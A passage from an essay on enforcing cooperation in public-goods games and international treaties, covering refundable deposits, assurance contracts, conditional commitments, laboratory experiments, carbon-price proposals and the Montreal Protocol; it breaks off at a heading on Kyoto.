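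A fee makes this coordination problem slightly worse. Suppose the deposit is 14 and the holder keeps 1 token of it to cover costs, even if the pact fails. Paying then brings 39 if everyone else pays and 19 if someone doesn't, while refusing brings 20. Gerber and Wichardt proved that with such a fee, only two outcomes remain, one in which everyone pays and one in which nobody does. This is a stag hunt with a low threshold for cooperation, since a player should pay if there is more than a 5% chance that all the others will.

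### Who holds the money, and will they keep it?

The scheme is attractive for sovereign states because nobody has to extract a fine from a country that has already cheated. The holder has the money and only needs to resist demands to return it. Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank as a possible holder. They also point out that, since the parties request the refund, the agreement can require them to prove that they contributed. A court that imposes fines usually has to prove that a party failed to contribute.

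Who bears the burden of proof matters when checking is imperfect. If the holder had to detect cheating itself and caught only four cheats in five, the deposit in the example would have to exceed 15 rather than 12. If each party has to produce evidence of compliance before getting its money back, a cheat has to forge that evidence, which is harder than avoiding detection.

A forfeited deposit also avoids much of the trouble with retaliation, because the other countries lose nothing by withholding it. If they share the money, they gain, but then have a reason to allege breaches that never happened.

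Whether the holder would withhold the money is harder to settle. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, says that any enforcement provision must be strong enough to deter cheating and that the parties must believe someone will apply it. Schelling's house buyer could escape his bet because a third person had the power to release him, and a deposit holder has the same power. The World Bank answers to its member governments, many of which would be depositors. A large member that had just forfeited billions could offer or threaten a great deal to get a lenient reading of the rules.

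In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) concede that their own scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". They raise the possibility of using a smart contract, a program that holds funds and releases them automatically when coded conditions are met, but leave open how far it could replace a trusted holder. Nobody can lobby a program, but someone still has to enter the data on whether a country has cut its emissions, and the parties could lobby that person.

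### Can the parties afford the deposit?

The example so far assumes that players have money besides their 20 tokens. A player who contributes 20 and deposits a little over 12 needs more than 32. For a player with total wealth e, where each unit contributed costs a and returns b to the contributor, Gerber and Wichardt calculate that the largest contribution the scheme can support is

e/(2a − b).

A player with 20 tokens can contribute at most 20/(2 − 0.4) = 12.5, because the other 7.5 are needed for the deposit. Each player then ends up with 32.5 tokens instead of the 40 they would get if everyone contributed everything. An ambitious target can therefore fail because the parties can't fund both the contribution and the deposit.

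The proposed remedy is to proceed in steps, where the public good allows it. After the first step, each player gets back 7.5 tokens and can contribute about 4.7 of them, using the other 2.8 as a new deposit. Each player's total contribution reaches 17.2 tokens after two steps and 18.9 after three.

Large parties pose a different problem. A deposit has to exceed what its owner would save by cheating, so a party with ten times the obligation, on the same terms, must post ten times the deposit. (A large country may also receive more of the benefit itself, which lowers the deposit required.) The scheme therefore needs the most money from the parties whose defection would do the most damage, and it has no way to make them pay. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest that countries could pledge government bonds, but a country's own bonds would make poor collateral, since a government willing to break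 the agreement might also refuse to honour them.

Paying the deposit in instalments reduces the burden further and can also sustain cooperation in an agreement with a known end date. If the parties play the earlier two-party game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, three times and know that the third round is the last, they will cheat throughout without deposits. Each could instead pay the holder 1.5 after the first round and another 1.5 after the second, and get the money back at the end unless someone has cheated or missed a payment. Cheating in the last round then gains 2 but forfeits the full deposit of 3. Cheating in the second round gains 2 but forfeits the 1.5 already paid and the 2 that cooperation would have added in the last round. Cheating in the first round gains 2 but loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, tying up the money this way costs each party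 0.42, compared with 0.57 if it paid all 3 at the start.

Salizzoni and colleagues proved that such schemes work for a wide class of games, provided that the game is long enough and everyone can see what everyone else does. Under grim trigger, all cooperation stops after a breach, but they found that large enough deposits allow some of the victims to keep contributing. If three of the four victims in the five-player game do so, the cheat gets 44 in every later round, compared with 40 under full cooperation. The deposit therefore has to cover an extra 4 for each remaining round, on top of the original 12.

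### Why five out of five differs from four out of five

Requiring every player to join solves the participation problem because no one can free ride on a pact that fails without them. A player who refuses to pay the deposit makes the pact fail and gets 20 instead of 52.

If the pact needs only four members, each member gets 0.4 × 80 = 32 and the outsider gets 52. Nobody gains by switching, since the outsider would get only 40 by joining, and a member who left would bring the pact down and get only 20. The deposit still gets all four members to contribute, but every player would rather be the outsider.

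The rules don't determine who that will be. Suppose the players decide simultaneously and each joins with the same probability. Then the only equilibrium in which anyone joins has each player joining with probability 0.8, and the pact fails about 26% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is about 33, compared with 40 under a rule that requires all five to join.

Laboratory results follow this arithmetic quite closely. In Cherry and McEvoy's *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013), participants could join an agreement and pay a deposit before deciding what to contribute, and they got the deposit back if too few joined. Groups achieved nearly full efficiency when the agreement required everyone to take part, but deposits were far less effective, and in some cases "disruptive", when it required only some of them. Dannenberg, Lange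 and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* found that few players joined a coalition whose rules made members take full account of one another's benefits.

*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that used fines instead of deposits, with 160 students in groups of ten. In each of 13 rounds, the students chose whether to join an agreement to produce one unit of a good that paid 3 experimental dollars to everyone in the group. They could see how many others had already joined or refused, but could not talk. Members could not cheat in two of the treatments, while in the other two they could, but faced an 80% chance of an audit and a fine of 6 experimental dollars.

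| Members required | Could members cheat? | Rounds in which an agreement formed | Members who kept their word | Average units produced, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 96% | – | 4.1 |
| 6 | no | 62% | – | 3.8 |
| 6 | yes | 54% | 68% | 2.5 |
| 10 | yes | 88% | 71% | 6.3 |

The unit cost 7 in the first row. Members in the other rows paid about 8 more, which in the last two rows represented the cost of running the audits. Because of this extra cost, the theory predicted that six would join instead of three.

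Raising the required number of members from six to ten made agreements more common and more than doubled production, apparently because compliant members earned more and nobody could profit by staying out while others joined. When a six-member agreement with audits formed, members who kept their word earned 7.7 on average, about the same as the 8 they would have earned with no agreement, while those who stayed out earned 21. With ten required, compliant members earned 15.5.

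Compliance was less encouraging. Cheating saved 4 experimental dollars and the expected fine was 4.8, so every member should have complied, yet almost a third did not. Ten experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so the expected fine exceeded the gain by only 8 cents. McEvoy and colleagues conclude that enforcement may have to be stricter than theory suggests. That would argue for a deposit well above 13 in the five-player game.

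### Deposits too small to deter

*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) reports that refundable deposits helped groups cooperate even when the deposits were smaller than the gain from cheating.

In theory, small deposits should do harm. With a deposit of 5 in the five-player game, a player gets 40 if everyone contributes but 47 by being the only one to cheat. If everyone cheats, all five lose their deposits and end up with 15, so nobody should pay the deposit. Cherry and McEvoy's explanation is that even a small deposit serves as a coordination device. This makes sense if many participants are willing to contribute as long as they expect others to. For them the game is already close to a stag hunt, and seeing everyone pay the deposit assures them that others will contribute. How well this works outside the laboratory depends on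 whether the parties are also willing to contribute if others do. A finance ministry that could save billions by cheating may be harder to reassure than a student who could save a few dollars.

Cherry and McEvoy also made the benefits of contributing uncertain, and the agreements remained highly effective. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, unenforced pledges failed when the tipping point was uncertain, because only the fear of catastrophe made contributing worthwhile. A deposit gives players a separate reason to contribute. If a token in the five-player game might return anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and players don't learn which before they contribute, a deposit of 13 still deters anyone who cares only about the average payoff from breaking the agreement. However, the two sets of experiments tested different kinds of uncertainty, so they don't establish that deposits would restore cooperation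 when nobody knows where the threshold lies.

### Letting the parties choose the threshold

The thresholds discussed so far were set from outside, but the parties to a treaty have to agree on the threshold themselves. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications from parties accounting for 55% of 1990 emissions. The Montreal Protocol on ozone needed 11, representing two thirds of 1986 consumption, and the convention protecting the north-east Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties.

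In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice ask why countries with an incentive to free ride would bind themselves with a minimum participation rule. In their model, countries choose such a rule in equilibrium. A simple reason is that they don't yet know who will be left outside. In the five-player game, the average payoff across members and outsiders is 32 with three members, 36 with four and 40 with five. A player who is equally likely to end up in any position would therefore vote for a minimum of five.

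McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested entry thresholds with 72 people in groups of six over 20 rounds. Each group voted on how many members an agreement needed, then each person decided whether to join. Members had to contribute. In half the groups every contribution was worthwhile, so the best agreement included all six. These groups adopted a six-member threshold in 72% of rounds, and full agreements formed in a large majority.

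In the other groups, contributions beyond the third produced nothing, so the most profitable arrangement was three members and three free riders. Groups adopted a threshold of three in about half the rounds, and when they did, the three-member agreement formed only about half the time. Overall, it formed in 23% of rounds. An agreement of all six formed in 18%, even though three of the six contributions added nothing.

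When benefits were equal, each member of a three-person agreement got 13.5 and each outsider got 23.5. If no agreement formed, everyone got 10. The last person needed to complete the agreement could see that refusing would lower their own payoff by 3.5 and each outsider's by 13.5. Some refused anyway, including a few who had voted for the threshold of three.

The experimenters attribute this to inequality aversion. In their model, a player's payoff falls in proportion to the average amount by which the others are ahead. That average is 6 for a member here, so a player will block the agreement if each unit of it bothers them more than losing 0.58 units of their own money. In the five-player game, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.4 if three join and two stay out, but 2.4 if four join and one stays out. If people block agreements because they dislike inequality, they should therefore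 accept an agreement with a single free rider much more readily than one that is barely profitable.

### Agreeing to be punished

Parties can also vote to create the enforcer. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) had groups of four play 20 rounds of a game like the five-player one. In each round, players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would punish any member who did not contribute everything. Those who volunteered then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to set up the organisation at a shared cost. A single vote against stopped it. Players who had not volunteered could benefit from the organisation without risking punishment.

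Theory predicted organisations of three members in one treatment and two in the other. By the final rounds, 70% to 100% of groups set one up, but about three quarters of these organisations included all four players. When all four volunteered, they went ahead 69% of the time in the first treatment and 91% in the second. When one or two held back, the rates fell below 23% and 38%. The volunteers often turned down an organisation that would have made them better off, because someone else would have benefited without joining.

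*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) compared groups of four with groups of eight and twelve, and found that the larger groups almost never formed an institution. Part of the reason is that the volunteers' vote had to be unanimous. If each volunteer independently votes yes with probability 0.9, the vote succeeds 66% of the time with four volunteers but only 28% with twelve. People in larger groups were also less willing to be bound in the first place.

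This seems to conflict with the groups of ten that formed complete agreements in 88% of rounds, but the results probably differ because the rules did. Those groups knew from the start that nothing would happen unless all ten joined, and they could watch the count rise. In Kosfeld and colleagues' game, a player could hold back and hope that the others would go ahead, and volunteers faced a second vote in which any of them could change their mind. A large group seems more likely to succeed if it fixes the requirement in advance and shows people how close they are to meeting it.

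### The price of a veto

The rule that removes free riding also lets every party stop the agreement, and a party that would lose from the agreement will stop it. If one of the five players gets only 0.15 from each token in the pool, full cooperation brings that player 15, less than the 20 it would have with no agreement, so the agreement fails unless the others compensate that player.

A party that gains from the agreement can exploit its veto too. The pact raises each of the five players' payoffs from 20 to 40. If one player could credibly refuse to join unless each of the others paid it 10, the others would still do better by paying, since they would keep 30 instead of 20. The holdout would end up with 80. But if two players tried this at once, each waiting for the other to give way, the pact might fail. The students in the groups of ten could not talk or demand side payments, so their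 high success rate is little evidence of how a unanimity rule would work among governments, which routinely bargain.

Lowering the threshold to four removes each player's veto, but players again compete to be the one who stays out. Another option is to make refusing less attractive. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment on projects that combine assets with different owners, under contracts that take effect only if a set threshold is reached. Offering a refund bonus to owners who agreed to take part reduced the holdout problem.

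## What does a promise of "I will if you will" achieve?

A conditional commitment is a binding promise to act in a stated way if others do the same or bind themselves to do so. One kind is a pact that takes effect only when everyone has joined. Parties can also make conditional commitments one by one, without negotiating a treaty. A party that makes one doesn't risk being the only one to hold back.

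Suppose each party in the two-party game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, can sign this pledge: "I will cooperate if the other party has signed the same pledge. Otherwise I will cheat." A's payoffs are then as follows, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B signs | B cooperates without signing | B cheats without signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| A cooperates without signing | 0 | 3 | 0 |
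| A cheats without signing | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A has no better option than signing, whatever B does. If both sign, neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the parties meet only once. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the same structure with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a "flexible" lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else.

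The pledge still has to be binding, which in this game means the penalty for breaking it must exceed 2. Making the pledge conditional makes the parties willing to accept enforcement, but someone else has to provide it.

### What the condition should refer to

If each party instead promises to do whatever the other does, both promises are kept whether the two cooperate or cheat together. If A promises to match B while B promises to do the opposite of A, no outcome satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. The shops cannot both keep their promises.

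They solve this by making each promise depend on the other party's promise rather than on that party's action. They define a commitment device as a rule that assigns its owner one action for each device the other party might choose. The pledge above meets this definition because whether B has signed is settled before either party acts.

Kalai and colleagues proved that any game with two players and finitely many options has a set of such devices that can produce, in equilibrium, every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least what the other cannot stop it from getting. In the running game this minimum is 1, since a party can always get 1 by cheating. The devices are voluntary, because each player can ignore them and play the original game. The folk theorem for repeated games covers the same payoffs, but this result doesn't require the game to be repeated or the players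 to be patient.

In the proof, each player submits a fallback action, a number between 0 and 1, and a joint plan, which can be a lottery over outcomes. If the two plans are identical, the device adds the two numbers, keeps only the part after the decimal point and uses it to draw the outcome. A player who picks a number at random can be sure the other hasn't rigged the draw. If the plans differ, each player takes their fallback action, chosen to hold the other to the minimum payoff.

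The lottery matters in games where the players can't both do well at once. Suppose two rivals get 2 each if both fight and 0 each if both give way. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. No fixed pair of actions gives both more than 2, but if they bind themselves to a coin toss over who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

The theorem assumes that each device can read the other correctly, that nobody can change a device afterwards, and that the players know each other's payoffs. Kalai and colleagues call their devices mathematical constructs that may not be "natural" in real life, and they leave open whether the players or an outside body would create them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, who can commit to reveal what they know if certain conditions are met. So payoffs alone don't rule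 out cooperation in a one-shot game, but someone has to build the devices and make them binding.

### Handing over the move

One candidate is a mediator, which Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define as a reliable entity that can ask players for the right to play on their behalf and then acts by rules fixed in advance. A mediator cannot force players to use it or control those who don't.

In the five-player game, each token in the pool returns 0.4 to every player. A mediator could contribute all 20 of each player's tokens if all five delegate to it, and contribute nothing otherwise. Each player gets 40 if everyone delegates, while a player who refuses gets 20.

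Monderer and Tennenholtz look for a strong mediated equilibrium, in which no group of players can switch strategies together and all gain. The five-player arrangement meets this condition. If four players leave and contribute everything among themselves, they get 32 each instead of 40, and smaller groups do worse.

A player who delegates their move to a mediator can no longer cheat. But this only works for moves that can be delegated. A bank can release money on a player's behalf, but a government can't easily give an outside body the power to close its coal plants.

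Computer programs could also make conditional commitments. In a program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, gives the basic example of a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it.

That rule fails if the two programs differ by a single space. A program called FairBot avoids this by cooperating if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots can each find this proof about the other, even though the reasoning looks circular. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do.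 Its experiments instead used language models to read and respond to other players' code, which worked in several simple coordination games and a foraging task. However, a model's approximate reading is weaker than a proof, and a player could write code to mislead the model.

The code a player shows may also differ from the code it runs. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that a player may hide part of its program or change it after inspection. Secure hardware can let outsiders check cryptographically which code is running, but researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware.

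### Conditional promises in the laboratory

*Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 96 students at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. They played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each student received 20 points per round, and each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every group member. In each round, the students said whether they accepted a group agreement and what they would contribute if it failed. If all four accepted, the computer made the agreed contributions for them. The agreement committed each student to contribute all 20 points in half of the groups and 10 points in the other half.

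| | Full agreement | Half agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that agreed in more than half of the rounds | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Payoff to each member after agreement | 32 | 26 |
| Average payoff without agreement | 21.8 | 23.7 |

About 80% of students accepted in the first round of both versions. That is low for an agreement that must be unanimous, since four people who each accept with probability 0.8 will all accept only 41% of the time. Acceptance then rose under the full agreement, and from the third round on, average contributions were at least 75% of the maximum. Under the half agreement, average contributions stayed below 50% in every round.

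The half agreement isn't a strong equilibrium, because all four students could refuse it, contribute 20 points each and get 32 instead of 26. Some students seem to have tried this. When no half agreement formed, those who had refused it contributed more than their group's average in 44% of cases, compared with 31% for those who had accepted it. But contributions outside the agreement declined over time. The most cooperative people can therefore refuse an unambitious agreement without getting anything better.

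Other experiments let people choose their own conditions. In Reischmann and Oechssler's *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018), each player sets the minimum number of contributors, including themselves, that they require before contributing. According to Gürdal and colleagues, contributions were higher than when people simply chose whether to contribute.

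Oechssler and colleagues extended the idea in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*. Their players send messages of the form "I am willing to contribute x units if in total y units are contributed", so they can avoid any risk of loss. In the five-player game, for example, promising 20 tokens if the total reaches 50 is safe because a pool of 50 returns at least 20 to each player.

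When players knew one another's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. This is weaker than it sounds, because an outcome can be efficient even when some players contribute nothing. Suppose three of the five players contribute everything, each on condition that there are three contributors, and the other two contribute nothing. The contributors get 24 each and the free riders get 44. Full cooperation would give everyone 40, so the outcome counts as efficient because the free riders would lose by the change.

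### Money back if the target isn't met

An assurance contract applies the same idea to fundraising. People pledge money, and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a target, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. A proposed compact among US states sets a similar condition. Its members would give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once states with at least 270 electors have joined.

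List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested refunds in a real fundraising campaign at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. They asked each of six groups of 500 to help buy a separate $3,000 computer for a new environmental research centre. The letters differed in how much of the cost seed money (earlier funding) had already covered, and in whether the centre would return donations or spend them on other things if the group missed its target.

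| Seed money | Amount still needed | Refund if target missed | Donors | Total donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | no | 17 | $202 |
| $300 | $2,700 | yes | 20 | $379 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | no | 33 | $805 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | yes | 31 | $863 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | no | 42 | $1,485 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | yes | 40 | $1,775 |

The refund promise raised donations by 21%, through larger gifts rather than more donors. But two of the three groups with refunds missed their targets. After returning those two groups' donations, the centre had $1,775 from the refund groups and $2,492 from the groups without refunds. In this campaign, seed money, which was contributed first and unconditionally, had a much larger effect than the refund promise. Donations were 5.6 times as high with $2,000 of seed money as with $300.

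Refunds leave a coordination problem, because someone who expects a project to fail has little reason to pledge. As Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) points out, a good project can have many equilibria in which it goes unfunded. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract. If the target isn't met, the organiser returns the pledges and pays each person who pledged a refund bonus.

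*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* gives the example of ten villagers and a road that costs $90. The road is worth $15 to each villager, and pledging takes $1 worth of trouble. If the organiser will build only when all ten pay $9, a villager gains $5 by pledging if the other nine do, but loses $1 if any of them doesn't. Everyone refusing is therefore an equilibrium.

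Now suppose the organiser promises to split $20 among those who pledged if the pledges fall short. At most nine people would share it, so each would get at least $2.22, which more than covers the $1. Pledging is then the best choice whatever the others do. All ten pledge, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

Agreement is harder to reach when the project doesn't need everyone, because each person would like to be the one who stays out. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* describes a holdout experiment with this problem, in which owners who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised the number of agreements to sell by 35%, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

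If a sponsor of the five-player pact that needs four members pays 10 tokens to everyone who joined a failed pact, the probability that each player joins rises from 0.8 to about 0.84, and the failure rate falls from 26% to 19%. Nobody joining is no longer an equilibrium, because a lone member would collect the bonus. But the pact can still fail, because every player would still rather be the outsider in a successful pact.

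Someone also has to fund the bonus and accept the risk of paying it. Offering it only to people who pledge early can limit the cost. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* that this restricted bonus increased fundraising success in an experiment. In a related summary, Cason and colleagues report that such designs nearly doubled the success rate and paid for themselves, even after counting failed campaigns.

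### One carbon price for everyone

Several economists want climate negotiators to replace separate national pledges, like those made in Paris in 2015, with a conditional commitment. In *Why Paris Did Not Solve the Climate Dilemma*, Cooper and colleagues argue for a reciprocal, common commitment, in which countries agree to follow the same ambitious rules if others do. Their preferred rule is a minimum price on carbon emissions, which each country could impose through a tax or a market in emission permits.

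MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) explain the reasoning with a game. Ten players have $10 each and pledge some of it to a common pot. A referee enforces the pledges, doubles the money and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 20 cents to every player. If each player contributes what they pledged, a selfish player pledges nothing. But if the referee makes everyone contribute the amount of the lowest pledge, the player who made that pledge can raise everyone's contribution by $1, which costs that player $1 and returns $2. The other players lose nothing by pledging more. So every player does best by pledging $10, and each ends up with $20.

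This solves the problem of how much to pledge but not whether to take part. If nine players take part and contribute $10 each, they end up with $18 each and the outsider with $28. Taking part also pays less as the group shrinks. With five members, an extra dollar from each returns exactly $1 to each, so selfish players gain only if there are at least six members. A seventh player would get $14 by joining and $22 by staying out, so the pact will probably stop at six, for much the same reason that Barrett's treaties stay small.

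Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the proposal with 500 people in Munich. In the main experiment, groups of four played a game in which players differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a common project. They first decided whether to join the negotiations, which lasted three minutes, and then invested. Some groups negotiated individual commitments. Others had to agree unanimously on a tailored amount for each member. In the remaining groups, each participant proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all participants. Investment figures are percentages of the level that would have been best for the group.

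| What the group negotiated | Took part, with enforcement | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored commitments | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| A uniform minimum | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The uniform minimum did better without enforcement than the other two did with it. Enforcement also helped the uniform minimum most, adding 31 percentage points, compared with 11 and 14 for the other two. Tailored commitments failed mainly because only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement. When negotiators did agree, their commitments averaged 87% of the best level.

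In this experiment, the single number helped because the players differed, although the usual objection is that countries differ too much for one number to suit them all. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made the players identical, equal contributions became the obvious tailored deal, and both methods produced nearly the same investment, 58% and 57%. But the differences in the main experiment were mild. If all four players had invested 75 points each, which adds up to the best total for the group, every player would have gained between 45 and 165 points, whereas an oil exporter may lose from any serious carbon price.

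*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) came closer to real conflicts of interest. At six universities in Germany and Switzerland, 120 students represented ten countries or blocs in day-long conferences. Half negotiated a uniform carbon price and half negotiated individual pledges. Average emission cuts for 2030 to 2050 were about 20% with the price and 5% with the pledges, although the difference was statistically significant only for 2050. Support for the agreements was 93% with the price and 80% with the pledges.

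The delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered to support a carbon price if the others kept it low, so some of the higher participation came from accepting a less ambitious price. Delegates for India and South Africa sometimes objected to paying the same price as rich countries, but the prospect of a fund for poorer countries helped to persuade them. A single price was also easier to accept because, under the rules, a given price would cut emissions by the same percentage everywhere and a border tax would apply to imports from countries outside the agreement.

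Supporters of a common price accept that it needs such additions. MacKay and colleagues propose payments from rich countries to poor ones that rise with the agreed price, giving poor countries a reason to vote for a higher price. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that with 192 countries, the lowest proposal could be close to zero. They suggest starting with a "climate club" of major economies and using border taxes and financial support to bring in the rest. Countries then have to bargain over the payments as well as the price.

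### When conditional promises do harm, or nothing

Conditional commitments can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. For example, a shop's promise to match any competitor's price seems good for customers, but it discourages price cuts, because a competitor that cuts its price gains no customers if the shop's price falls too. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, when all sellers make this promise, each does best by charging the monopoly price, which solves the sellers' collective-action problem at their customers' expense.

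The commitment folk theorem also covers very unequal deals. Suppose A in the two-party game commits first, promising to cooperate 40% of the time if B binds itself to always cooperate, and to cheat if B doesn't. B gets an average of 1.2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts, and A gets 4.2. Xiong (2018) proved in a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that no party could gain from a different outcome without another losing. That would rule out mutual cheating but still allow this deal.

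Conditional promises also don't always get cooperation started. In the table at the start of this section, if B cheats without signing, A gets 1 whether it signs or cheats. Both parties refusing to sign is therefore still an equilibrium, although neither would lose by signing. Everyone pledging nothing is likewise an equilibrium in the ten-player game, because a single higher pledge wouldn't change the lowest one. If signing lowered a party's payoff at all, a party that expected the other to refuse would prefer to refuse too.

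A party can also word its condition so that it never has to act. In Reischmann and Oechssler's experiment, a player in a group of n could promise to contribute if at least n + 1 people did. Less obvious versions can arise without bad faith. If A will cut emissions by 20% once B has cut by 30%, and B will cut by 20% once A has cut by 30%, both can keep their word forever without cutting anything. Vague conditions can also let a party avoid acting. An AI company that promises to pause if its rivals take "comparable" steps can always judge that those steps fall short.

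The advantage of committing first can also make players race to commit. Kalai and colleagues describe two players who want the same indivisible thing, such as custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, both get nothing. A player who visibly commits to insisting before the other can respond gets 3, so both have a reason to hurry, but if they commit at the same moment, both get nothing. They can avoid this by signing a contract, before either commits, that lets sealed envelopes decide who gets the prize. Each player submits an envelope containing a 1 or a 2. The first player wins if the numbers match, and the second wins if they differ. A player who picks at random gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other does.

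## What held members to the ozone and climate treaties, and what did not?

Governments have tried several of these devices in treaties on the ozone layer and the climate. The Montreal Protocol combined an entry threshold with penalties for staying out. The Kyoto Protocol had an entry threshold and a penalty for missing a target, while the Paris Agreement relies on pledges that governments choose for themselves.

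| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Cut, and later phase out, substances that destroy ozone | Industrialised countries cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–2012 | Each country sets its own pledge and renews it every five years |
| Needed for entry into force | 11 countries with two thirds of 1986 consumption | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 55 countries with 55% of world emissions |
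| Cost of breach | Mostly exhortation, with threats to trade and funding in a few cases | 1.3 tonnes off the next period's allowance for each tonne over the limit | Criticism |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade with members in the substances and some products containing them | None | None |
| Result | Every country joined, and use fell by about 99% | The United States never joined and Canada left, but the others complied | Nearly every country joined, the United States left, and emissions remain near their record |

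### Montreal: substitutes, trade restrictions and a fund

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once standard in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The original Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. Members then tightened it several times, eventually requiring industrialised countries to stop almost all use by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

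The economics of the ozone treaty were unusually favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits to the country at well over $1 trillion even if no other country acted, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. The United States therefore had good reason to act alone, but it stood to gain more than twice as much if other countries acted too.

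Costs were low because industry could find substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. But companies had little reason to develop more expensive chemicals until they expected governments to restrict the cheap ones, so the treaty was partly responsible for the substitutes that helped it succeed. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, notes that members could tighten the Protocol partly because innovation had brought substitutes to market. Negotiators also exempted "essential uses" for which no substitute existed.

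The Protocol also restricted trade with non-members. Members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990, and later stopped selling them CFCs and buying their CFC-containing products, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and a manufacturer gained little by moving its factory there. These restrictions were effective from the start because the treaty could not take effect until countries with two thirds of world consumption had joined.

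Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and had less reason to pay for a solution. In 1990 a group led by India refused to strengthen the Protocol unless rich countries set up a compensation fund. The resulting Multilateral Fund had nearly $1 billion to distribute by the end of the decade. Victor judges that few developing countries would have joined without the fund, and that even fewer would have done much to comply.

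Low costs explain much of the conduct of rich countries, most of which phased out the substances faster than the Protocol required. Victor doubts that they would have banned nearly all of them so quickly without a treaty, and credits pressure from their own voters. The fund best explains why poorer countries acted. The effect of the trade restrictions is the hardest to measure, since a successful threat never has to be carried out. By 2009 every country had joined, so there were no non-members left to punish. The restrictions probably mattered most for countries that might otherwise have hosted the displaced industry, because neither low costs nor a modest fund would have deterred them.

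The Protocol's procedure for dealing with breaches did much less to hold members to the treaty. Negotiators postponed designing it until most of the commitments were in place, and by then the countries that feared strong enforcement would accept only a weak version. According to Victor, the procedure could handle minor violations. Russia openly violated the agreement in the 1990s and changed course only in response to large compensation payments and threats of trade sanctions, both from outside the procedure.

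### Kyoto: a penalty that members could walk away from

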